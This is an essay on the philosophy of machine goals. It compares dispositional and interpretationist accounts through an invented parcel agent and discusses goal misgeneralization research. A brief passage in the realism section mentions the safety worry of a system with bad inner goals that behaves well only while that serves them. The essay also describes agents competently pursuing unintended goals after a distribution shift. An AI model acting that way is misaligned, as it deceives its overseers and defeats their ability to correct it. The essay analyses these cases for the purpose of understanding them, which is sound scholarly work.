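# Machine goals as dispositions or as real patterns: two middle positions compared

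## What it means to say that a trained system has a goal

A goal ascription is a statement that a system has a goal, for instance that a chess program is trying to win or that a thermostat aims at 70 degrees. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a statement true. Some hold that a system has a goal only if something inside it represents the goal and drives its behaviour. Others hold that talk of goals is a convenient way to predict the system and describes no fact about it. Two other accounts fall between these. Dispositionalists think a goal is a profile of how the system would act under various conditions. Interpretationists, among them the philosopher Daniel Dennett, think it is a pattern in behaviour that an observer can see by treating the system as a rational agent.

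Most of this debate concerns human belief, and much of it is older than modern artificial intelligence (AI). It bears on machines because developers mostly train their systems instead of writing the goals in by hand, and then have to find out what goals, if any, the training has produced. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes between a system believing that a war has broken out and having a war as its goal. There is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents, as Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge at the outset of *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*.

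### What training settles and what it leaves open

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Training starts from random weights. The network receives an input and produces an output, a scoring rule grades the output, and an algorithm calculates which small changes to the weights would improve the grade and makes them. This repeats, often millions of times. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training agents, the grade comes from a reward, which is a number that the designers attach to what happens when the agent acts. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a paper on whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, Goldstein and Levinstein liken training to natural selection, except that mutations are random while the algorithm moves the weights towards lower error.

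The grade depends only on behaviour in the situations that training contained. For example, an invented agent delivers parcels in a building with a door on each of its four sides. It earns a reward of 1 for taking a parcel to the correct door and 0 for taking it anywhere else. Its designers gave it 1,000 training deliveries, and in every one the correct door was both the red door and the north door. The agent reached that door 960 times and another door 40 times.

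A network that steers by colour and a network that steers by compass direction could both have a success rate as high as 96 percent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which two settings of the weights do equally well on the training data but can still differ on later data. Which one the designers get depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on the network's inductive biases, which are its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others.

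One might hope that more deliveries would help. They would not, and a formula from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, makes it easy to see why. They infer an agent's goal from its path by Bayes' rule:

P(R | path) ∝ P(path | R) × P(R)

Here R is a candidate goal, written as a reward function. P(R) is how plausible that goal was beforehand, and P(path | R) is how likely an agent pursuing it would be to take the path that the observer saw. Now put in the two doors (an application of the formula, not an example of theirs). In the training building, "reward for the red door" and "reward for the north door" pay exactly the same for every possible path. So P(path | R) is the same for both, and it cancels:

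P(red | path) / P(north | path) = P(red) / P(north)

A thousand deliveries, or even a million, do not change the odds between the two candidates. The 40 misses do not help either, since they count equally against both. To change the odds, an observer needs evidence from outside the record: knowledge of which features such networks learn most easily, an inspection of the network's internals, or deliveries in a building where the red door is not the north door.

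That last possibility is a distribution shift, a change between the conditions of a system's training and the conditions it now meets. If someone repaints the building so that the red door is on the south side, the agent may break down and wander the corridors, or it may carry its parcels quickly and reliably to the wrong door. Researchers call the second outcome goal misgeneralization, which means that after a distribution shift the system competently pursues something other than the goal its designers intended. Langosco and colleagues observed this in an agent they had trained in a video game where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it. The difference between incompetence and a wrong goal also matters for repairing the system. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that a better model of the environment,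 which would normally cure incompetence, can make a system with a wrong goal worse, because the system then plans more effectively towards the wrong thing.

Shah and colleagues use a deliberately thin definition, on which a system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view that behaviour as performing the corresponding task well. The system needs no inner representation of the goal and no desire for it, and the same behaviour may be consistent with several goals. By this standard, the parcel agent's training record is consistent with either the red door or the north door as its goal. This is enough for an engineer who wants to classify failures, but it does not establish whether the agent *has* either goal.

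### Representational realism and instrumentalism

Representational realism is the view that a system has a goal only if an internal state represents that goal and drives behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of a similar view of belief, on which a believer stores a representation of some fact and that representation helps cause the believer's behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) states the view for desire as well as belief. To desire something, on this view, is to have an internal representation of it with the appropriate causal powers. The parcel agent would therefore have the goal of reaching the red door if some state of its network represents the red door and steers the agent there.

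The main attraction of realism is that the question about the doors can have a definite answer even when behaviour does not settle it. A realist can also easily describe the case that most worries safety researchers, a system with bad inner goals that behaves well for as long as doing so serves them. For some systems, the inner goal is also easy to find. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss "language agents", programs built around a language model that keep their memories and aims in text files. One such agent's initial description included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agent went round a simulated town inviting everyone.

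The parcel agent has no text file, so a realist would have to look for its goal in its network. Arghal and colleagues tried something similar with a language model that they had instructed to move to a goal square on a grid. They trained probes, small classifiers that read information off a network's internal activity, and recovered a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal square, along with plans several steps long. The agent's moves broadly fitted what the probes recovered. This is real evidence of inner representation, but weaker evidence of a represented *goal*, because the model's instructions included the whole grid, and a map with the goal square marked on it could just as well be part of how the system represents its situation. A realist also needs to find a state that makes the agent go to the square, not only one that records where the square is.

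The main difficulty is that a network may contain no such state, or none with a precise content. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that different systems can pursue the same goal by quite different internal means, so they need not share any state that a probe could find. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the raw weights which task each network had learned, but it did no better than chance. The experiment alone does not prove much, because the networks sorted artificial data points and had nothing one would ordinarily call a goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the classifier may be at fault. Their argument about different internal means does not depend on the experiment.

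Another long-standing problem is how precisely a goal can be specified. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked what a frog is snapping at when it snaps at a fly. Small black dots in the frog's surroundings are often flies, so a frog that aims at dots eats as well as a frog that aims at flies, and natural selection cannot favour one over the other. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. The essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* attributes the problem to his assumption that the frog has an inner goal with perfectly exact content. The essay proposes instead that a trained network picks up a collection of rules of thumb triggered by different situations, which people may then find it convenient to summarise as a goal. If the parcel agent is like that, a strict realist has to conclude that it has no goal at all despite its 960 correct deliveries, which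 many people will find hard to accept.

Instrumentalism is the view that goal ascriptions are useful tools and describe no fact about the system. A recent overview, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), presents the intentional stance in this spirit, as a practical strategy "without any metaphysical implication". The intentional stance is Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. An instrumentalist can use whatever goal-talk predicts well without searching the network for goals or defending any claim about what is in it. The view also fits people's well-known tendency to credit simple programs with understanding, as they did with the 1960s chatbot ELIZA, an impression that came from the users themselves.

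But if no fact about the system corresponds to a goal ascription, it is hard to see why such ascriptions predict anything. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) makes this argument by comparing agency to gravity. Physicists treat the explanatory success of gravity as evidence that gravity exists, and List thinks the explanatory success of agency is evidence for agency in the same way. He answers the objection that an AI system is "really" just an algorithm by saying that a correct low-level description does not make a high-level one incorrect, just as people can be made of cells and still vote for reasons.

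List gives a good argument that the parcel agent has *some* goal. The argument cannot establish which, because "it is after the red door" and "it is after the north door" are equally useful given the training record. The repainted building also raises a problem for the instrumentalist. If the agent heads for the south side with its parcel, we would naturally say that the north-door ascription was false, perhaps all along, but a strict instrumentalist can say only that it has stopped being useful.

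### The two accounts in between

Dispositionalism is the view that having a goal is having a suitable set of dispositions to act, and on some versions to think and feel, in certain ways. A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions. Salt, for example, has a disposition to dissolve in water even while it is dry. On this view, the parcel agent's goal depends on what it would do in buildings it has never entered as well as on what it did in training.

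Interpretationism is the view that to have a goal is to be well interpreted as having it. In Dennett's version, a good interpretation picks out a real pattern, which is a regularity that lets an observer describe the data in fewer bits than listing every item would take. On this view, the parcel agent has a goal if treating it as a rational agent with that goal describes its behaviour simply and accurately enough, even with some errors.

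Both accounts are middle positions because their defenders reject the instrumentalist's claim that goal ascriptions cannot be true or false and the realist's claim that a goal requires an inner sentence or symbol. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call both views "representationally lightweight". Something in the network must produce the behaviour, but neither account specifies its form.

The two middle accounts are not sharply separated from instrumentalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Dennett as a "soft" instrumentalist, for whom beliefs are about as real as the equator. No red stripe runs through the Congo, yet it is true that the Congo lies on the equator. Since statements about the equator can be true or false, soft instrumentalism is compatible with both middle accounts, which oppose the harder kind. Dennett does make one concession that matters for the two doors: two incompatible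 interpretations may sometimes be equally good, in which case there may be no fact about which is correct.

Applying an account of human belief to machine goals takes two steps. The first, from belief to desire, is fairly safe. *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes* (Schwitzgebel 2012) applies its dispositional account to desiring and intending as well as believing, and Dennett's intentional stance involves ascribing beliefs and desires together. Chalmers treats a machine's goals as the counterpart of desires, which has the advantage that people do not usually assume a thing needs a mind to have a goal. The second step, from people to machines, is less secure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that interpretationism and the versions of dispositionalism that leave feelings out both allow language agents to have desires, and that on some of these theories even a simple reinforcement learning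 agent could have beliefs. One can infer from their argument that the parcel agent could have a goal in the same sense, but the inference fails on any version of dispositionalism that requires feelings for having a goal, unless the agent has feelings.

### Red door or north door?

Is the parcel agent's goal the red door, then, or the north door? A realist would open up the network and look for the state that does the steering. An instrumentalist would see nothing to find out. The dispositionalist and the interpretationist both think that the answer, if there is one, lies in what the agent does and would do, and the training record does not contain it. Whether they would give the same answer is less clear, and there are four places where they might part:

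1. Goals never acted on. If nobody ever repaints the building, the agent may never face a choice between red and north. Could it still have one of the two goals and lack the other?
2. Error. On 40 deliveries the agent went to some other door. Did it fail to reach a goal that it had, or do the misses count against its having the goal?
3. What makes a goal one goal. "The red door", "the north door" and "the door that is both red and north" all fit the record equally well. What would make one of these descriptions correct and the others incorrect?
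4. Conditions unlike training. The red door is now on the south side, and the agent sets off with a parcel. Which way should an observer expect it to go, and how confident should the observer be?

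## Goals as profiles of dispositions

To answer the question about the two doors, a dispositionalist has to say which dispositions make up the goal of reaching the red door and how reliably the agent must have them.

### Stimulus, manifestation and causal base

A disposition has a stimulus, the condition that triggers it, and a manifestation, the behaviour that results. For salt, the stimulus is contact with water and the manifestation is dissolving. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, gives the rule of thumb that an object has a disposition if the matching conditional statement is true, in this case "if someone put the salt in water, it would dissolve". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the modern practice of tying dispositions to conditionals in this way goes back to Rudolf Carnap's work of the 1930s.

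A disposition has a causal base, the internal property that makes the object behave as it does. Salt is soluble because it is a crystal of charged particles that water can pull apart. In the parcel agent, the causal base is the network's weights and the way its designers connected its units.

A dispositionalist accepts that the agent would never reach a door without the disposition's causal base, but identifies the goal with the disposition, not the base. Two agents with very different weights therefore have the same goal if they would act alike in the relevant conditions. An engineer who searched the weights and found nothing resembling a red door would not have shown that the agent lacks the goal.

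### Why a goal needs beliefs

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave an influential pair of definitions in 1984, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote. In paraphrase:

- A system *desires* P if it has a disposition to act in ways that would tend to make P true, supposing that its beliefs were true.
- A system *believes* P if it has a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires, supposing that P and its other beliefs were true.

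Ruth Barcan Marcus defined belief similarly in 1990. On her definition, to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were so, given one's desires, needs and external circumstances.

The "supposing" clause in the definition of desire allows an agent to have a goal even when bad information makes its actions fail. A courier who drives to a customer's old address still wants to reach the customer, because the drive would have worked if the customer had not moved.

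The same clause makes it hard to read a goal off behaviour alone. Suppose that the agent sets off north in the repainted building, where the red door is on the south side. Its goal may be the north door. But its goal may also be the red door, if it is going by an old map that has the red door on the north side. There are four combinations:

| The agent's goal | Where it takes the red door to be | Which way it walks |
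|---|---|---|
| Red door | South | South |
| Red door | North, as in training | North |
| North door | South | North |
| North door | North, as in training | North |

Three of the four lead north, so an observer who sees the agent walk north learns little about its goal unless she also knows what it believes. A walk south is better evidence that it wants the red door, but not conclusive, since an agent that wanted the north door but had its compass reversed would also walk south. The observer does best to change only the agent's information, for example by letting it look at all four doors before it sets off.

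This is an old difficulty for behaviourism, the view that mental states are nothing but dispositions to outward behaviour. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gives an example and credits the argument to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Someone who wants an ice-cream cone will take one only if she knows what it is. She will leave it if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke, and she may refuse it to avoid owing anyone a favour.

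Stalnaker's definitions allow for this, but they also seem circular, since each mentions what the other defines. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, argues that behaviourists can avoid this circularity in the same way as functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles. If behaviourists may refer to causal bases, they too can use a Ramsey sentence, which describes a state's role without using any mental words. Suppose the parcel agent's network has two internal properties, X and Y (the example is not Schlosser's). Showing the agent a red door on a different side changes Y but not X. While X stays the same, the agent walks south when Y has one value and north when Y has another. If X changed, the same value of Y could lead the agent somewhere else. X is then the goal and Y is the belief.

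This solution works only if the network has two properties that can vary separately, and a network that reacts to its compass by something like reflex may not have them. Relying on it also moves a dispositionalist some way towards realism, although X does not have to be a sentence or a picture of a door.

Schwitzgebel avoids the circle by not trying to reduce mental talk to anything else. He wants to know when we can properly say that a person believes something, and the answer can mention the person's other beliefs. That is reasonable for people, since hardly anyone doubts that people have beliefs. It is less helpful for the parcel agent, because people still dispute whether the agent has any beliefs or goals.

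### How reliable a disposition has to be

The agent went to the wrong door on 40 training deliveries, so the flat statement "if it has a parcel, it goes to the red door" is false. It would be too strict to conclude that the agent has no disposition to go there. Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals*, replace the single conditional with a proportion, and Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, explains how their proposal works. In slightly simplified form:

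x is disposed to M in condition C if and only if x would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases.

A C-case is one specific way condition C could come about. If C is "someone drops it", one C-case is a drop from exactly one metre onto a floor of a certain hardness.

Vetter describes two examples that motivate the formula. A sturdy concrete block has a single weak spot and would shatter if it landed on one particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. Nobody would call it fragile, although it would break in that one case. Conversely, a crystal glass that would survive one odd kind of fall is still fragile. So breaking in one case is too little and breaking in every case is too much. The formula also makes sense of degrees, since one glass can be more fragile than another if it would break in more cases. (Philosophers also discuss finks, masks and mimics, which respectively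 remove a disposition when someone tests it, block its manifestation, or produce the behaviour without it.)

The formula can separate agents that the training record cannot. Take two versions of the parcel agent, one steering by colour and one by compass. Let the C-cases be deliveries in buildings where the red door is on each of the four sides equally often. Assume that each agent misses the door it steers for on 4 percent of deliveries, and that these misses fall evenly on the other three doors. The colour agent reaches the red door in 96 percent of cases. The compass agent reaches it 96 percent of the time when it is the north door and about 1.33 percent of the time when it is not:

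(1/4 × 96%) + (3/4 × 1.33%) ≈ 25%

So the colour agent is disposed to go to the red door, but for most choices of threshold, the compass agent is not.

But that result depends on which buildings one counts. If 99 out of every 100 buildings are like the training building, the compass agent reaches the red door about 95 percent of the time and would seem to have the disposition. For Manley and Wasserman, the suitable proportion depends on context. Something must also determine how much weight each kind of case gets, and nothing inside the agent does. A dispositionalist can reply that people who ask about a goal want to know what the system would do when the candidate goals call for different actions, so those cases should weigh most. This reply is sensible, but it makes the answer depend partly on which candidates the questioner has in mind.

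Vetter amends the account to handle dispositions that involve chance. Suppose an object has a 99 percent chance of breaking however someone drops it. If a C-case counts only when the object would definitely break, then no case counts and the object is not fragile, which is absurd. Vetter therefore makes each case completely specific, a whole possible course of events with the object at its centre, so that the object breaks in about 99 out of 100 cases. Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random, and without some such amendment they would have hardly any dispositions.

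### Stereotypes and in-between cases

A goal consists of more than one disposition. Schwitzgebel's account of belief uses the term "dispositional stereotype" for the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with a state. In his example, someone who believes there is beer in the fridge is disposed to say so when asked, to look in the fridge when she wants a beer, to conclude that there is beer in the house, and to feel surprised if she finds none. Personality traits work in much the same way. A person is hot-tempered if she fits the stereotype well enough, even though no particular behavior is required.

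Since Schwitzgebel's account covers desire as well as belief, one can write out a stereotype for a goal. For the goal of reaching the red door, part of the profile might be:

1. If the agent has a parcel and sees the red door, it carries the parcel there.
2. If someone repaints the building and the agent sees the new colours, it goes to the side where the red door now is.
3. If an obstacle blocks its usual route, it finds another way to the red door.
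4. If it reaches a door and sees that the door is not red, it keeps the parcel and goes on looking.
5. If it finds out, while it is still waiting for a parcel, that the red door has moved, it works out a new route before it sets off.

Each of these five dispositions holds only other things being equal. An agent with a flat battery would show none of them, but that wouldn't count against its having them. On Schwitzgebel's account, no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for having the goal. Whether a system has the goal depends on how many of the dispositions it has and how central those are to the stereotype. The philosopher Devin Curry argues that dispositionalism needs interpretivism, his name for a form of interpretationism, to remain tenable as a theory of this superficial kind.

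Some systems will fit the profile only partly. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, who sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun when she is talking about a man. It seems fine to say that she believes the rule if the question is which side she would take in a debate about it, but not if the question is whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in Spanish. Her case is different from being 60 percent confident, because she is quite sure of herself in each situation. Schwitzgebel thinks that once someone has described all her dispositions, "there are no further facts to report".

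The parcel agent could be like Ellen. It might go to the red door in bright light and to the north door in dim light, finding its way round obstacles in both. If asked which door the agent *really* wants, a dispositionalist would describe this pattern, including the light levels, and deny that there is anything more to discover.

This is an attractive way to treat a messy network, but it relies on dispositions clustering together, which they may not do in machines. Schwitzgebel says that belief stereotypes would have little purpose if most people were like Ellen. They are useful because people who have some of the dispositions in a stereotype tend to have the rest. Nobody has shown that the dispositions of trained networks generally cluster in the human way. An agent that finds its way round obstacles to the red door may still drop its parcel at a blue one, which an observer relying on the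 human pattern would not expect.

### With or without conscious experience

Dispositionalists disagree about which dispositions belong in the profile. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call an account *narrow* if it includes only dispositions to behave and to enter other mental states, for example by drawing a conclusion. They call it *wide* if it also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. Stalnaker's and Marcus's accounts are narrow, while Schwitzgebel's is wide because it includes the disposition to feel surprised at an empty fridge.

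Schwitzgebel includes experience to handle cases like the philosopher Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", imagined creatures that have beliefs and desires about the weather but are constitutionally unable to act on them. A purely behavioural account would have to deny that they have these attitudes. On Schwitzgebel's account, they can still feel and think as people with those attitudes do, and their incapacity excuses the missing behaviour.

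The choice of account affects whether an unconscious machine can have goals. On a narrow account, the parcel agent can fully have the goal of reaching the red door whether or not it is conscious. On Schwitzgebel's account, an unconscious machine with the right behaviour and the right thought-like transitions is at best a borderline case. The hedonic theory of desire is stricter still. On that theory, to desire that something be so is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be so, and if no machine is conscious, then no machine desires anything.

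Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini favour narrow accounts. They can conceive of someone acting from a sense of duty without getting any pleasure from it, and they think we could know that visiting aliens had desires while remaining unsure whether the aliens were conscious. They also know of no argument from Schwitzgebel that conscious dispositions explain anything that cognitive ones do not. Their case is persuasive for goals in particular, because a goal guides what a system does, and the parcel agent's goal would seem to guide it just as well if it felt nothing on arrival.

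### Reinforcement learners and Smallville

Stalnaker's and Marcus's are the theories on which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would credit a simple reinforcement learning agent with beliefs, if it responds differently to changes in its surroundings in a way that promotes its goals. The parcel agent seems to meet this condition, since it takes one turning when it is on the east side and another when it is on the west, and it usually arrives. However, the condition presupposes that the agent has goals, so meeting it does not by itself show that the agent has any. One would have to check, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say elsewhere, whether the agent's whole set of dispositions is that of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

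The condition may also be too broad. A thermostat responds differently to a cold room and a warm one, and its responses keep the room at 70 degrees. A dispositionalist can either accept that thermostats have very simple goals or require a richer profile. Most thermostats do nothing comparable to finding another route or planning in advance, so a profile like the one for the red door would exclude them.

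Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's stronger example is the language agent that planned a Valentine's Day party in a simulated town called Smallville. The program that runs the town's agents uses a language model to score how important each memory is, draw general conclusions from the memories, and write a daily plan that later events can change. The party planner invited the residents, asked them what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take this behaviour to be part of a disposition to bring about a successful party, given what the agent had observed. They add that the agents consult their goals when deciding whether to attend to something new, and some philosophers think directing attention is part of what desires do.

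The planner's behaviour fits the account well, though it shows only what one agent did, and a disposition also covers what the agent would have done. The agent's text file suggests that it would have found another venue if the first had closed, because the aim was still written there and went into each new plan. But for a dispositionalist, the sentence in the file is only part of the disposition's causal base. If the sentence stayed in the file but the agent stopped doing anything about the party, even when nothing prevented it, the agent would no longer have the goal.

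### What the surface leaves out

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel holds that actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, along with some passing cognitive states, settle all the facts about belief. He calls this view *superficialism*. Critics object that it leaves out whatever explains the behaviour. Gilbert Ryle, an early dispositionalist, accepted something close to this consequence. As Block reports, Ryle thought that a thing's brittleness is merely the fact that it breaks easily, and does not cause it to break. If goals are like that, then "it went to the red door because that was its goal" describes the behaviour as typical of the agent without identifying what produced it.

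In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) develop the objection for in-between cases. They follow Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, two defenders of representationalism, in distinguishing between failing to store information and failing to access it. In one of their cases, Ben reads an email saying that a bridge on his way to work is closed and tells his wife about it, but the next morning he drives towards the bridge anyway. Perhaps an old belief that the bridge is open still controls his driving, or perhaps he has only the new belief and, half asleep, fell back on habit. Moore and Botterill complain that a superficialist, in reporting that Ben partly fits the stereotype, neglects a difference between these two explanations.

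The parcel agent that follows colour in bright light and compass direction in dim light raises the same issue. Its camera may fail to pick up colour in dim light, or training may have given it separate rules for day and night. An engineer needs to know which, because a better camera would fix only the first problem. Dispositionalists can reply that, with a better camera, an agent with faulty vision would go to the red door at night, while one with separate rules would still go north. A long enough profile would therefore include the difference, but it would not explain why the agent has one profile and not the other. To find that out, the engineer has to study the causal base.

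Moore and Botterill's other argument is that the great majority of beliefs have no stereotype, because what a belief leads someone to do depends on her other mental states. Socrates believed that his cup held hemlock and drank it. Believing that it is 6.30 a.m. makes one person leap out of bed and another go back to sleep, and believing that Napoleon died on St Helena does not dispose most people to do anything much. This argument is much weaker against goals. On Moore and Botterill's view, beliefs are information, and what a person does with information depends on her attitudes. The goal of reaching the red door has a more definite effect on behaviour. The agent's movements will vary with its beliefs, but they would all tend to get the parcel to the red door if those beliefs were true.

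### The machine that looks everything up

Block's argument is more radical. He defends what he calls psychologism, the claim that two systems could be exactly alike in everything they do and would do, yet only one of them be intelligent, because of how they process information. But he says it would be crude chauvinism to deny intelligence to Martians who behaved as we do merely because their mental machinery was very different from ours.

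Block's example is a machine that holds conversations of up to, say, an hour. Its builders have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with exactly what the two of them have typed so far, and prints the next line. It can answer as an intelligent person would, but it only looks up its replies. Block concludes that it has no intelligence, and hence that no disposition to behave is enough for intelligence.

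Block's example is about intelligence, but it also applies to goals. Imagine a parcel agent that works from a table. The table lists every sequence of camera images the agent could receive during a delivery and, for each sequence, the next movement a competent seeker of the red door would make. This agent would follow the red door round a repainted building and go past blue ones. Its outward behaviour would match the profile, yet many people would say that the goal belonged to whoever wrote the table.

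The table would be too large ever to be built. Even a camera with only 100 pixels, each registering red or not red, can produce 2^100 images, roughly 10^30, and a delivery with 50 images has around 10^1505 possible sequences. Common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at about 10^80. So nobody will mistake such a machine for a trained agent. But Block's argument requires only that the machine is possible in principle, because dispositionalism is a claim about what having a goal is.

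One response is to deny that the behaviour is the same. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, and not its inner processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. This response could help with a table that covers a limited range of situations, since a proportional formula can count the cases the table leaves out. It is harder to see how it would help if the table covers every building the agent could enter.

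A narrow dispositionalist can point instead to cognitive dispositions. The last item in the profile is working out a new route before setting off, and the agent with the table fails it because it never works out a route at all. This seems right, but not every narrow dispositionalist can say it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that Stalnaker picks out the inner states themselves by their role in explaining behaviour, and on that approach some state of the table machine might count as a route. To exclude the table, the account has to require that the agent's internal processing be organised in a certain way, and it is then no longer purely about the surface.

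Schwitzgebel could also say that the table lacks part of the profile because it has no conscious experiences. That might explain why the table is not a full believer, but if ordinary trained networks are also unconscious, it does not explain any difference between them and the table.

Schwitzgebel answers the general demand for depth by appealing to what we want from such ascriptions. In his blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), he imagines that aliens arrive whose inner workings are unknown to us. One of them says there is beer in the fridge, goes there when it wants one, and is surprised to find none. Schwitzgebel thinks this should be enough for us to call it a believer, whatever is inside it. But the example shows only that we need not know how the alien works before we ascribe a belief. Block could agree, since he thinks the same of his Martians, but he would add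 that we might withdraw the ascription if we opened up the alien and found a lookup table.

Schwitzgebel also doubts that the realist has a better account. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he argues that representationalists have trouble saying which of many similar representations caused a given action. In the blog post, he argues that if they say a system stores a representation whenever it has the right dispositions, they are dispositionalists with a misleading vocabulary. If they instead commit themselves to a specific inner design, they may well be wrong, and he mentions the almost uninterpretable insides of deep learning systems as a reason to expect complexity. He accepts that a representational mechanism may turn out to explain the dispositions, but denies that having the belief consists in having the mechanism.

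This reply is partly a bet on what researchers will find. In an earlier post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he wrote that he would abandon dispositionalism if cognitive science identified the structure a person has when she believes a particular thing. The bet is riskier for machines, because researchers can read and alter every weight in a network, which they cannot do with a brain. If they found one structure in every agent that seeks the red door and in no other agent, it would be tempting to call that structure the goal.

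Block's machine is also a problem for interpretationism. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that interpretationists and narrow dispositionalists agree that what matters is how a system is disposed to act across a range of possible circumstances. They quote Dennett's view that a system whose behaviour we can predict well from the intentional stance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". An observer who treated the table-driven parcel agent as wanting the red door would predict its movements extremely well. An interpretationist therefore has to accept that the agent has this goal or explain why predicting its behaviour well is not enough.

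## Goals as patterns seen from the intentional stance

Dennett calls a well-predicted system a believer because of his general account of how people predict things. The details of that account determine whether he must say the lookup table has a goal.

### Three ways of predicting

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works out what a thing is made of and what is acting on it, then applies the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen if she leaves a pot on the burner too long. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. This method works only if the clock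 is functioning as designed. Predicting what the clock will do after somebody pumps it full of liquid helium requires the physical stance.

The intentional stance is a further shortcut. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs it ought to have given its situation and which desires it ought to have given its purpose, and predicts that it will act on those desires in light of those beliefs. For example, a person playing chess against a computer predicts that it will not take her knight because she assumes that it wants to keep its rook and believes the capture would lose it a few moves later. She does not need to know anything about the program to make this prediction.

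Dennett counts any system as a "true believer" if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously", with no further condition. One lucky prediction does not count, and neither do vague predictions that would fit almost any outcome, to which he attributes the apparent successes of astrology.

The rule about desires needs care when applied to a trained system. People ought to want survival, food and comfort, and hardly anyone disputes that they do. But if the parcel agent ought to want whatever its designers wanted, an observer would have to treat every trip to the wrong door in the repainted building as a mistake by an agent with the right goal, and could never discover that training had produced a different one. It is better to treat the rule as a first guess. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that summarises Dennett's position for AI safety researchers,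 quotes his view that a system's beliefs are those it has in the "best (most predictive) interpretation". If the same applies to goals, the observer should give up the designers' goal as soon as assuming another goal gives better predictions.

### The bar-code frames

People can see patterns that aren't there, such as faces in clouds, so Dennett needs a way to tell real patterns in behaviour from imagined ones. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) starts with an example that has nothing to do with minds. He uses one program to print six rectangles of dots, which he calls frames. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots, and in each row groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, forming five black bars, a pattern he calls "bar code". The program also adds random errors, or noise. One frame is almost perfect, two have 25 percent noise, and another has so much noise that nobody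 could tell it from a random scatter.

Suppose someone has to send a frame to another place. The crudest method is to send the bit map, which gives the colour of each dot in turn and takes 900 bits for any frame. A much shorter message is enough for the almost perfect frame: ten black, ten white and so on, except for the following dots. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, on which data are random if no description of them is shorter than the bit map. A pattern in the data is real if there is a shorter description, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

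A badly spoiled frame can still pass this test. If a fraction p of the dots have the wrong colour, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about this many bits (a standard result that Dennett does not work out):

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)]

When p is 25 percent, the list takes about 730 bits, which leaves 170, more than enough to describe the bars. When p is 50 percent, the list takes all 900 bits, so describing the bars only makes the message longer.

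The description must belong to a general scheme. One could send the last frame by transmitting the letter F, but only to someone who already had a copy labeled F. A scheme with a name for every possible frame would need names 900 bits long. Similarly, one can always invent a "goal" of doing exactly what the agent did, which would fit the record perfectly, but stating that goal in full would take as many bits as the record itself.

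People do not always want an exact copy, and Dennett distinguishes three attitudes to noise. People may care about every exception, care only about the amount of noise ("bar code with 25 percent noise"), or ignore the noise ("bar code"). All three are possible with the parcel agent. An engineer investigating the 40 misses wants to know which deliveries they were, an insurer wants the 4 percent figure, and a visitor who asks what the machine does only wants to hear that it takes parcels to the red door.

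### A chess player made of dots

Dennett uses the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, to move from patterns of dots to minds. The game has a grid of square cells, each either on or off. A cell's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly two are, the cell stays as it is. If exactly three are, it will be on. Otherwise it will be off. This rule is the entire physics of the Life world, and anyone who applies it can predict every cell perfectly.

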